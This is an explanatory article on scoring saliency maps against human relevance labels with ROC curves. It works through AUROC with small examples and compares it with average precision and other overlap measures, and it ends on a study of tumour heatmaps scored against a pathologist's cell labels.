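# ROC curves for scoring saliency maps against human relevance labels, and the effects of scaling the scores

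## How does an ROC curve compare a saliency map with human labels?

A saliency map, also called a heatmap or attribution map, scores each part of an input to a machine-learning model. Each score, called an attribution score, is meant to show how much that part mattered to the model's output. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the atoms of a molecule. To check a map, researchers often ask people to mark the relevant parts of the input, then measure how well the high scores match the marks. A common tool for this is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection theory. It plots the share of relevant parts selected against the share of irrelevant parts selected as one goes through the parts from highest score to lowest. The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes the comparison as a number between 0 and 1.

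### Where the scores come from

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution for a network $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ relative to a baseline input $x'$ with nothing to see in it, such as a black image. The attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$. A score can be negative, which means that the part counted against the output, as a beak might count against the class "cat".

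Whether negative scores actually occur depends on the method. Five methods are enough to show the range:

- Gradient maps use the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes; Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, kept only the size of that rate, so their maps have no negative scores, though other researchers keep the sign.
- Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the total for each part by the distance that part has moved, which gives signed scores that sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.
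- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes it back through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it in proportion to what they contributed, and its scores can be negative because contributions can be.
- Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late layer in an image network, weights each by its average gradient, adds them together and sets every negative total to zero, so its scores are never negative.
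- Occlusion covers a patch of the input with a neutral value and records how far the output falls, which gives a negative score wherever the output rises.

The last three descriptions are based on formulas in Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). The survey credits occlusion to Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).

Saliency methods can disagree badly about the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At the input $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns the variable an attribution of 0, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 assigns it the whole change of 1. Methods also disagree on real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six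 methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The maps therefore need to be compared with an outside standard, and human judgement is the obvious candidate.

### Yes/no labels and continuous scores

A relevance label is a yes/no mark, usually made by a person, that shows whether part of the input is relevant to the task. For images, the most precise kind is a mask, which follows the outline of the object or lesion. A bounding box is quicker to draw but includes any background in its corners. In text, annotators highlight the relevant words.

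Point marks come mostly from a neighbouring field, where "saliency" means predictions of where people will look in a picture. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) used 300 photographs, each viewed for two seconds by 39 people while a camera recorded where their eyes rested. The saliency maps in that field predict human gaze rather than explain a classifier, but the scoring problem is the same, and researchers there studied it early and thoroughly.

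Some labels come from software instead of people. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on explaining models that analyze retinal scans, takes its masks of retinal tissue from segmentation software. The software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) generates artificial time series together with their masks.

The labels have only two values, but the scores are continuous. A pixel with a score of 0.37 counts as relevant or irrelevant only once someone sets a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off is hard to defend. Simonyan and colleagues had to choose cut-offs when they used their maps to outline objects, and different choices would have given different outlines. They treated pixels above the 95% quantile of the map as samples of the object and those below the 30% quantile as samples of the background, then used a colour-based algorithm to classify the rest.

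Relevance mass accuracy avoids choosing a cut-off by computing the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask. Relevance rank accuracy selects as many top-scoring parts as there are relevant ones and counts how many of the selected parts are relevant. The ROC curve uses every cut-off in turn.

### Building the curve on eight pixels

Fix a threshold and select every part that scores at or above it. Two fractions then describe the selection:

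$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{relevant parts selected}}{\text{all relevant parts}}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{irrelevant parts selected}}{\text{all irrelevant parts}}.$$

The comparison treats the map as a classifier that predicts the human label of each part. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) as the threshold on the scores falls from above the highest score to the lowest.

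Take an image of eight pixels. A person has marked three of them as relevant, and their scores are A = 0.9, B = 0.4 and C = −0.05. The other five are irrelevant, with D = 0.2, E = 0, F = −0.1, G = −0.3 and H = −0.8. As the threshold falls, the pixels enter the selection one at a time:

| Threshold | Pixel that enters | Label | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | – | 0 | 0 |
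| 0.9 | A | relevant | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | B | relevant | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | D | irrelevant | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 0 | E | irrelevant | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| −0.05 | C | relevant | 1 | 2/5 |
| −0.1 | F | irrelevant | 1 | 3/5 |
| −0.3 | G | irrelevant | 1 | 4/5 |
| −0.8 | H | irrelevant | 1 | 1 |

Each relevant pixel moves the curve up by 1/3, and each irrelevant pixel moves it right by 1/5, so the curve is a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. A and B move it up to 2/3, D and E move it right to 2/5, C moves it up to 1, and the remaining irrelevant pixels move it right along the top edge.

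Zero has no special standing in this procedure. C has a negative score, so on a literal reading of the map it counted slightly against the output, yet it enters ahead of three irrelevant pixels and the curve credits the map for that. H presumably had a large effect on the output, in the negative direction, and it comes last, behind E, which had none. A ROC curve on signed scores therefore orders the parts by how strongly they spoke *for* the output, which differs from how much they mattered. (Any scaling that changes this order, such as dropping the signs, can change the curve.)

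Signed scores are a bigger problem for relevance mass accuracy. The scores of the three relevant pixels sum to 1.25 and those of all eight pixels to 0.25, so the share of attribution inside the mask would be 500%. Using this measure on such a map requires handling the negative scores first.

The area under the staircase consists of two rectangles. Between false positive rates of 0 and 2/5 the curve has a height of 2/3, and from there to the right edge it has a height of 1:

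$$\tfrac{2}{5}\times\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{3}{5}\times 1 = \tfrac{4}{15} + \tfrac{9}{15} = \tfrac{13}{15} \approx 0.867.$$

### The same number from counting pairs

The value 13/15 is also the fraction of pairs, each made of one relevant and one irrelevant pixel, in which the relevant pixel has the higher score. Three relevant and five irrelevant pixels make 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. A and B each score higher than all five irrelevant pixels, while C scores higher than F, G and H but lower than D and E. The relevant pixel therefore has the higher score in 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 of the 15 pairs.

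The two values must agree, because each irrelevant pixel moves the curve one step to the right and adds a strip 1/5 wide to the area beneath it. The strip's height is the true positive rate at that step, which is the share of relevant pixels that score higher than the irrelevant one. The strips for D and E are 2/3 tall, and those for F, G and H are 1 tall. The total area of the strips is therefore the number of pairs in which the relevant pixel scores higher, divided by the number of all pairs.

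Statisticians know the pair count as the Mann–Whitney or Wilcoxon statistic, a test of whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, made the connection familiar to radiologists. They credit Green and Swets with the proof that the area equals the chance of telling signal from noise when one of each is on offer, and Bamber with the link to the Wilcoxon statistic. With $m$ relevant parts scoring $r_1, \ldots, r_m$ and $n$ irrelevant parts scoring $u_1, \ldots, u_n$, the formula is

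$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S(r_i, u_j), \qquad S(r,u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r > u,\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } r = u,\\ 0 & \text{if } r < u.\end{cases}$$

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant part scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counted as half. This holds however the two sets of scores are distributed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 13/15 if A had scored 0.41 or 9,000 instead of 0.9.

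The geometry also explains why a tie counts as half a win. Suppose C had scored exactly 0, the same as E. Every threshold would then admit both or neither, so the curve would go from (1/5, 2/3) to (2/5, 1) in a single slanted line. Only half of the small rectangle between these points would lie under the curve, instead of all of it as when C scores just above E. C now has three wins, one tie and one loss, so the area is 13.5/15, or 0.9.

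Ties are rare when a method produces finely graded scores, but common when many parts share one value. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated CT images from 109 patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of these patients, 51 had the disease and 58 did not, which makes 2,958 pairs of one patient with the disease and one without. The diseased patient's image had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, the same rating in 310, and the lower rating in 161. Counting each tie as half gives 2,642 out of 2,958, or 0.893, which is also the area under the ROC curve when its points are joined with straight lines.

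### Reading 0, 0.5 and 1

An AUROC of 1 means that every relevant part outscores every irrelevant part. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that classify molecules, notes that some threshold then separates the two groups perfectly. An AUROC of 0 means that every irrelevant part outscores every relevant part. Reversing the signs of all the scores would turn the 0 into a 1, so such a map contains as much information about the labels as a perfect one. A researcher who finds a value close to 0 should probably check for a sign error first.

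Random scores give an area under the curve of 0.5 on average. A map with the same score everywhere gets exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. A map that is far from random can also get 0.5, for instance if it ranks half of the relevant parts above all the irrelevant ones and the other half below them.

Bylinskii and colleagues computed baselines for their gaze data that help in interpreting intermediate scores. Chance scored 0.50. A blob in the middle of the frame, the same for every photograph, scored 0.78, because people tend to look at the middle of pictures. One person's recorded gaze, used to predict everyone else's, scored only slightly higher, at 0.80. The smoothed map that represents an unlimited number of viewers scored 0.92. Even this map probably scored below 1 because fixations are marked as single points. The pixel next to a fixated one counts as irrelevant, though any sensible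 map gives both nearly the same score.

So a score such as 0.78 is hard to judge without knowing what a trivial map would score on the same labels. The score also depends on which parts count as irrelevant. For the scores above, these were all the pixels where nobody's gaze had landed. When Bylinskii and colleagues instead used the places where people had looked in *other* photographs, which also cluster in the middle, the central blob's score fell from 0.78 to 0.51.

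### What the comparison is a comparison with

Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider relevant. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed.

An AUROC against human labels is on its face a measure of plausibility, since its formula doesn't include the model. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical images, calls the overlap between attributions and segmentation masks an established measure of plausibility. A map can be faithful to the model without being plausible. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a model that has learned a shortcut, an accidental feature of the pictures that goes with the right answer. A map that correctly highlights the shortcut may look wrong to a user who expected to see the object. The same can happen with features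 that aren't accidental. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients highlighted both a cabbage butterfly and the leaf it was sitting on, and they allow that such context may really contribute to the prediction. If the human label were a box around the butterfly, the highlighted leaf pixels outside the box would count as false positives.

### Other areas that go by the name "AUC"

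Papers on saliency maps often report an "AUC" (area under the curve) without naming the curve, which may not be an ROC curve. The most frequent source of confusion is the deletion and insertion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a test of faithfulness and which uses no human labels. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) describes how it works. For deletion, the researcher blacks out the image piece by piece, starting with the highest attribution score, runs the model again after each step, and plots the class score against the share of the image removed. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the pieces in the same order.

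The deletion area also has a different scale from AUROC. With a good map, the class score collapses early in the deletion test, so a smaller area is better. Gomez and colleagues report a deletion area of 0.0286 for Grad-CAM on a network that identifies bird species. If that number were an AUROC, it would mean that the map almost always ranked irrelevant pixels above relevant ones.

Another "AUC" measures the classifier's performance rather than its saliency maps. It is a true AUROC, with the same formula, but each pair consists of two whole images, one with the disease and one without, as in Hanley and McNeil's example. The score is the model's prediction. A model can have a high AUROC for classification while its saliency maps rank pixels no better than chance against a doctor's mask. In its methods, *SAIL* uses AUROC to measure how well the models classify retinal scans, and insertion and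 deletion AUC to measure the faithfulness of the maps. For agreement with the retinal masks, it reports relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy instead.

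## Why is the area under the curve used, and what does it overlook?

AUROC is appealing mainly because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, a choice that can greatly affect the result. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) tested GNNExplainer, which scores the edges of a graph by their importance to a neural network's prediction. For one class of predictions, the 6 highest-scoring edges contained 65% of the relevant edges on average, and the 20 highest-scoring edges contained 98%. Both figures are correct, so if a researcher reports only one, the result depends heavily on the number of edges chosen.

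AUROC also doesn't require scores to be on a common scale. A score of 0.4 means something different in a gradient map, in Integrated Gradients and in Grad-CAM, so comparing raw values across methods makes little sense. But every method ranks the parts of the input, and researchers can compare those rankings.

The area under the curve has a chance level of 0.5 whether the labelled object fills 1% of the picture or half of it, which makes results from different pictures easier to average and interpret.

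### Maps as classifiers of eye fixations

The practice developed in research on gaze prediction. Researchers in that field treat the saliency map as a classifier that separates fixated pixels, where the eye rests, from unfixated ones. According to Bylinskii and colleagues, the area under the resulting ROC curve became the field's most widely used measure.

Fixations are few. A viewer typically makes four to six in two seconds, while the picture has hundreds of thousands of pixels. The common versions of the measure differ mainly in which of those pixels serve as the irrelevant ones:

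- The Judd version uses all the unfixated pixels and takes every distinct score as a threshold. It first adds a tiny random amount to each score to break ties, which on average gives each tie the usual half credit.
- The Borji version draws random pixels from the whole picture, as many as there are fixations, and averages the result over 100 draws. It lowers the threshold in steps of 0.1, so it approximates the Judd version rather coarsely.
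- The shuffled version uses places where people looked in *other* pictures. Bylinskii and colleagues took them from ten pictures at a time and again averaged over 100 draws.

Papers do not use the names of these AUC variants consistently. Mancas and Riche (2025), in *Metrics for Saliency Models Validation*, describe Judd's version as drawing as many random pixels as there are fixations and repeating the draw a hundred times, which is close to what Bylinskii and colleagues call Borji's version. Mancas and Riche credit Borji with the shuffled version. A paper that reports "AUC-Judd" therefore needs to state where its irrelevant pixels came from. Mancas and Riche also list "percentile", a measure that Peters and Itti introduced in 2008. It is the share of all pixels that score lower than a fixated pixel, averaged over the fixations. This is the same as AUROC, except that it handles ties differently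 and includes fixated pixels in the comparison.

### A blob in the middle of the picture

A map can do well on gaze data without using the picture, as the central blob in the previous section did, partly because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. The table compares the blob with the other baselines that Bylinskii and colleagues computed. The last column gives another measure, normalized scanpath saliency, which is the average score over the fixated pixels after the map is normalized to zero mean and unit standard deviation.

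| Map | AUROC (Judd) | Shuffled AUROC | Normalized scanpath saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for unlimited viewers | 0.92 | 0.81 | 3.29 |
| One viewer's fixations, smoothed | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.65 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Fixations from a different photograph | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Uniform map | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

On AUROC, the blob scores nearly the same as a real person's gaze and higher than a damaged copy of the correct map. Bylinskii and colleagues made that copy by taking the smoothed map of everyone's fixations and setting half of its above-average pixels to zero, which lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.77.

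The blob and the person score almost the same, probably partly because of the measure and partly because of how people look at pictures. One viewer's map is close to blank over most of the photograph, so it barely ranks the places that only other people looked at, whereas the blob ranks every pixel. The person scores much higher than the blob on normalized scanpath saliency, which takes the height of the peaks into account.

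Shuffling widens the single viewer's lead over the blob from 0.02 to 0.13, because the blob's score drops almost to chance while the viewer's drops only to 0.64. The estimated score for unlimited viewers also falls, from 0.92 to 0.81, so a shuffled score of 0.64 is closer to the practical ceiling than it looks.

Wloka and Tsotsos (2016), in *Spatially Binned ROC*, object that the shuffling correction assumes one can separate how striking something is from how the picture is arranged. If a photographer composes a portrait around a face in the centre, people look at the face both because it is a face and because it is in the centre, yet a map that correctly marks it gets little credit under shuffling. Wloka and Tsotsos would rather measure an algorithm's spatial bias directly than correct for it, so they propose a binned version of the ROC score that shows the bias while keeping the ordinary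 evaluation. With it they found a significant central bias in two gaze predictors, Graph Based Visual Saliency and Context-Aware Saliency, and much less in three others. Bylinskii and colleagues are also wary of shuffling, because a ranking can mainly reflect which designers built a central preference into their models.

Photographs with relevance labels probably have the same problem, because the objects people outline are often the ones the photographer centred. Shuffling is harder to define for masks than for point fixations, but it is easy to score a central blob against the same masks and report the result beside the saliency methods' scores.

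### When few pixels are relevant

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, of which 100 are relevant, and a threshold gives a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. This point lies close to the ideal top left corner of the ROC plot, and the area under a curve that runs through it in straight lines is 0.925. But the selection contains 90 relevant pixels and 495 of the 9,900 irrelevant ones, so only 15% of the selected pixels are relevant. A highlighted region showing this selection would be almost six times the size of the object.

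The share of selected parts that are relevant is called precision. If $\pi$ is the share of all parts that are relevant, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With the same rates of 90% and 5%, precision would be 67% if a tenth of the pixels were relevant and 95% if half of them were. The point on the ROC curve is the same in all of these cases.

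A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. Average precision summarizes the curve by computing the precision from the top of the ranking down to each relevant part, then taking the mean of those values.

Two invented maps of the 10,000-pixel picture show how far AUROC and average precision can diverge. In the *patch map*, a bright patch of 495 background pixels scores above all 100 relevant pixels, which score above the rest of the background. In the *haze map*, 95 of the relevant pixels score highest, the whole background comes next with a faint haze of low scores, and the other five relevant pixels score lowest. Both maps have an AUROC of exactly 0.95, because in each one a relevant pixel scores above an irrelevant one in 95% of the possible pairs. But average precision is 0.09 for the patch map and 0.95 for the haze map.

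### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many textbooks and papers recommend precision-recall curves over ROC curves when one class is rare, usually citing *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015). The paper gives an example of a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 on 20 items. The classifier's precision is 0.6 if ten of the items are positive and 0.33 if only five are, but its ROC coordinates and accuracy stay the same. Saito and Rehmsmeier conclude that a ROC plot can give a misleading impression of reliability on imbalanced data.

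The advice is still current. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains that the false positive rate divides by the number of negatives, so a large number of false positives can still give a low rate. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also warns that ROC curves can mislead when classes are imbalanced. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area for a narrower reason. Its method is for tasks that must control the share of false positives among the selected items, which the ROC area doesn't measure.

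Two papers from 2024 dispute the general advice. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues simulated classifiers on 10,000 items, with one positive for every 99, 9 or 1 negatives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. They kept the score distribution of each class the same, so that only the mix of classes changed. The median AUROC stayed constant, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. At one point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with ninety-nine. Richardson and colleagues trace the advice to an aside in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which gave an intuition but no numerical demonstration.

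Imbalance therefore doesn't inflate AUROC. A study of tumour heatmaps, discussed in the next section, claims that AUROC suits imbalanced data, and in this sense the claim is right. The patch map's 0.95 accurately measures how well the map ranks relevant locations above irrelevant ones, pair by pair, but it is a poor guide to what someone will find at the top of the ranking.

The other paper shows exactly where the two summaries part. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that

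$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{average precision} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\operatorname{mean}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{s(t)}\right].$$

Here $t$ runs over the scores of the relevant parts, FPR$(t)$ is the false positive rate with the threshold at $t$, and $s(t)$ is the share of all parts that score at or above $t$. The second formula divides each false positive rate by $s(t)$, which is tiny near the top of the ranking and close to 1 near the bottom, so false positives near the top are penalized far more.

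Both invented maps have a mean false positive rate of 0.05. In the patch map, the rate is 0.05 at every relevant pixel, and $s(t)$ is only 0.05 to 0.06 there, so dividing by it makes the penalty nearly as large as it can be. In the haze map, the rate is 0 at 95 relevant pixels and 1 at the other five. At those five, $s(t)$ is about 1, so dividing by it barely changes the penalty.

McDermott and colleagues also consider correcting a single mistake, in which an irrelevant pixel ranks directly above a relevant one, by swapping the two. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the swap takes place. With 100 relevant and 9,900 irrelevant pixels, that amount is one pair in 990,000. Average precision rises more if the swap is near the top. They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter for the intended use, not on how rare the positives are. Mistakes near the top deserve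 more weight if false alarms do more harm, and mistakes further down do if misses are worse. If no particular use is intended, there is no reason to prefer correcting one mistake over another, which favours AUROC.

(Their review of over 1.5 million papers, for which they used a language model, found that researchers often repeat the general advice without a citation or credit it to papers that don't argue for it.)

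The arguments in this dispute apply only partly to saliency maps. Richardson and colleagues object to the precision-recall curve because precision depends on a dataset's mix of classes, which may differ elsewhere. That objection is weak for a single picture. The object fills 1% of this picture for every viewer, and precision measures how much of the highlighted region they see belongs to the object. People also judge maps mostly by the top of the ranking. In a crowdsourcing experiment by Li and colleagues, which Bylinskii and colleagues summarize, the most salient locations largely determined which of two maps people thought was closer to the true one. Average precision therefore seems the better match for heatmaps that people will look at.

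Averages over many pictures are another matter. Saito and Rehmsmeier note that a random ranking gets a precision-recall area of about $\pi$, which is 0.01 for an object that fills 1% of a picture and 0.4 for one that fills 40%. A mean over both pictures mixes the quality of the method with the size of the objects. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the chance level, dividing by it, and rescaling the range between chance and 1, and none of the three removed the dependence on the mix. The estimates can also be rough: *Resolving power* (2023), a paper on comparing evaluation measures, notes that an empirical precision-recall curve is imprecise with small samples and strong imbalance, which is a fair description of a sentence with two relevant words. It is therefore sensible to report both summaries, as *WOMBAT* does for each molecule. (It leaves out molecules in which every atom is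 relevant, because AUROC has no value without irrelevant parts.)

### Crossing curves and partial areas

The patch map and the haze map tie on AUROC because their curves cross. The patch map's curve runs along the bottom until the false positive rate reaches 0.05, then jumps to the top. The haze map's curve jumps to 0.95 at once and stays there until the right edge. According to *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026), a paper on evaluating forecasts, one curve is objectively better than another only if it dominates it, meaning that it is nowhere lower. Ranking crossing curves by their areas involves a subjective choice about which part of the plot matters. When one curve does dominate, AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve give the same ranking, as *Resolving power* points out, so the choice between the two measures matters only when curves cross.

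Richardson and colleagues suggest a compromise for people who care about the top of the ranking. They compute the area only up to a false positive rate of 0.1 and rescale it so that chance still scores 0.5. The result still doesn't depend on the class mix. In the invented example, the patch map scores 0.74 and the haze map scores 0.97.

A score of 0.74 is still too high for a map whose top 495 pixels are all wrong. The limit of 0.1 allows 990 irrelevant pixels, which is almost ten times the size of the object and enough to include the whole patch. With a limit of 0.01, the patch map's score falls to 0.50, while the haze map's stays at 0.97. For small objects, the partial area reflects what a viewer notices first only if the limit is much lower than the customary 0.1.

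### The complaint from graph explanations

The same dispute exists in research on graphs, where some papers report AUROC as "accuracy", which Himmelhuber and colleagues consider a pitfall. They used an artificial graph with 300 ordinary nodes and 80 small "houses" of five nodes each, and trained a network to classify each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. GNNExplainer then scored the edges, and the edges of the house counted as relevant. A second dataset had rings of six nodes attached to a tree.

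| Type of node | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Top of house | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Shoulder of house | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Bottom of house | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ring | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Himmelhuber and colleagues say that the many irrelevant edges lower the false positive rate and make the result too optimistic. The drop from 0.98 to 0.51 doesn't establish that by itself, because the two measures have different chance levels. More interestingly, the explanations for shoulder nodes are far better than those for ring nodes by AUROC, but slightly worse by precision-recall area. Different shares of relevant edges in the two datasets may explain part of this reversal, but it would also be expected if some irrelevant edges near the top of the shoulder rankings were placed above a small number of relevant ones.

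They also object that AUROC measures only ranking, not the probability that an explanation is correct. This is true, but it applies equally to the precision-recall curve they recommend, which also depends only on the order of the scores.

### Other measures of agreement

Write $R$ for the set of relevant parts and $S$ for the set that a chosen threshold selects. Two standard measures of their overlap are

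$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|S \cup R|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|S \cap R|}{|S| + |R|}.$$

IoU is "intersection over union", and $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The two always rank selections in the same order, since $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. At the threshold in the earlier example, which selects 90 relevant and 495 irrelevant pixels, IoU is 0.15 and $F_1$ is 0.26. A variant of $F_1$ is the norm in salient object detection, which builds software to outline the most striking object in a picture. According to Mancas and Riche, 85% of that field's publications use it, usually with a weighting that favours precision over recall.

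IoU and $F_1$ use the magnitudes of the scores only if the researcher's threshold does. Selecting the top 5% of pixels uses only the ranks of the scores, while selecting every pixel above half the maximum uses their magnitudes, so a single extreme score can change which pixels are selected.

The pointing game uses only the part of a picture with the highest score. It counts a hit if that part is relevant and a miss if not, and the result for a set of pictures is the share of hits. The test is crude for one picture, but it requires no threshold and matches a common use of heatmaps, finding the peak.

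Relevance rank accuracy uses only ranks. It selects as many parts as there are relevant ones, so $S$ and $R$ have the same size, and precision, recall and $F_1$ all equal its value. However, the number of parts to select comes from the label. Himmelhuber and colleagues object to this practice in their own field because choosing the size of an explanation from the known answer leaks information that a user wouldn't have.

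Relevance mass accuracy uses the magnitudes. For scores $a_i$, none of them negative, it is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R} a_i}{\sum_{i} a_i}.$$

A uniform map scores $\pi$, the share of parts that are relevant. The same sum works for several regions at once, and *SAIL* uses it to show how the attribution in a retinal scan is divided among the retinal layers.

Applying all these measures to the invented maps requires giving the pixels scores. In the patch map, the patch scores about 1, the relevant pixels about 0.9, and everything else 0. In the haze map, the 95 top-ranked relevant pixels score about 1, the background about 0.1, and the last five relevant pixels 0. Small differences in score break the ties.

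| Measure | Patch map | Haze map | What it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 | all ranks |
| Average precision | 0.09 | 0.95 | all ranks, with most weight at the top |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0 | 0.95 | which parts rank in the top 100 |
| Pointing game | miss | hit | which part ranks first |
| IoU, threshold 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.95 | which scores exceed 0.5 |
| $F_1$, threshold 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.97 | which scores exceed 0.5 |
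| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.15 | 0.09 | all magnitudes |

Relevance mass accuracy is the only measure here on which the patch map scores higher. The haze is faint, but its scores add up to 990 over 9,900 pixels, against 95 for the relevant pixels. It barely affects AUROC. Bylinskii and colleagues describe the same behaviour in gaze prediction, where a map with many low-valued false positives gets almost the same area as a clean one. This is consistent with the finding that AUROC weighs all mistakes equally. Each misranked pair lowers AUROC by the same amount, but an irrelevant pixel with a low score is in few misranked pairs, because few relevant pixels score even lower.

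Whether background haze should count against a map depends on what the scores mean. Integrated Gradients scores sum to the change in the model's output, so if that method had produced the haze map, it would have assigned over 90% of the change to the background. A measure that overlooked this would miss the main result. But if the haze were only a constant offset in a gradient map, relevance mass accuracy would give the map a lower rating because of something of little interest.

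### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose a map gives each of three relevant pixels a score of 0.9 and each of five irrelevant pixels 0.1, while a second map gives them 0.501 and 0.500. In both maps, every relevant pixel scores higher than every irrelevant one, so AUROC is 1 for both. Yet on a scale from 0 to 1, the first map would show a clear contrast and the second would look uniformly grey. Relevance mass accuracy is 0.84 for the first map and 0.375 for the second, which is almost exactly the share of pixels that are relevant, three out of eight.

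AUROC doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores because it depends only on which is higher. Bylinskii and colleagues therefore advise against it for uses such as image compression and cropping, where it matters how much more salient one region is than another. They also report that AUROC has begun to saturate on their benchmark, so it separates competing models less and less well, and they attribute this to its dependence on order alone.

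A high area doesn't determine where to set the threshold either. *Mathematics of Data Science* notes that the ROC curve doesn't give a unique threshold, and mentions the common rule of thumb of choosing the one whose point lies nearest the top left corner. This rule can be unreliable when few parts are relevant. The point with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate is only 0.11 from the corner, yet 85% of the pixels selected at that threshold were irrelevant. The rule also requires labels, which someone looking at a new picture doesn't have.

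When the AUROC is 1, the curve reaches the top-left corner, and every threshold in the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant pixels is equally good by this rule. The gap runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in the first map and from 0.500 to 0.501 in the second. A threshold of 0.6 therefore selects exactly the right pixels in the first map but no pixels in the second.

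## What did the test show for tumour heatmaps and a pathologist's labels?

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) used ROC curves to evaluate heatmaps of cancer tissue. They trained neural networks to tell tumour from healthy tissue on microscope slides and computed heatmaps for the networks' decisions. They then tested whether cells a pathologist had labelled as cancer scored higher than other cells. They describe most of the processing steps between the network and the ROC curve.

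### Three networks and 8,486 labelled cells

The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and showed skin melanoma, invasive breast cancer or lung adenocarcinoma. A pathologist outlined regions of normal and diseased tissue, and the researchers cut these regions into 200 × 200 pixel patches, each labelled as tumour or no tumour. For each cancer, they fine-tuned a copy of GoogLeNet, a standard pretrained image-recognition network, on the patches. They held back a fifth of the patients for testing.

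To test the heatmaps, a pathologist labelled individual cells on five held-out tiles for each cancer. Each tile was 1,000 to 2,000 pixels on a side, much larger than a patch. The cancer cell counts in the table come from the supplement to the 2019 version of the paper.

| Cancer | Patients | Patches | Patches with tumour | $F_1$ on test patients | Labelled cells | Cancer cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
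| Melanoma | 38 | 26,746 | 71.6% | 0.87 | 3,961 | 2,247 |
| Breast | 72 | 2,748 | 84.0% | 0.95 | 1,803 | 820 |
| Lung | 39 | 13,165 | 36.5% | 0.90 | 2,722 | 1,650 |

The $F_1$ score here measures how well the network classifies patches, averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size. It doesn't involve the heatmaps.

Hägele and colleagues recommend AUROC for imbalanced classes, but the imbalance among the labelled cells was slight. Cancer cells made up 45% of them for breast cancer, 57% for melanoma and 61% for lung cancer. The pathologist left out cells that were ambiguous or hard to identify because of the way the tissue was cut. This probably makes the test somewhat easier, because cells that are hard for a pathologist to identify may well be hard for a network to classify too.

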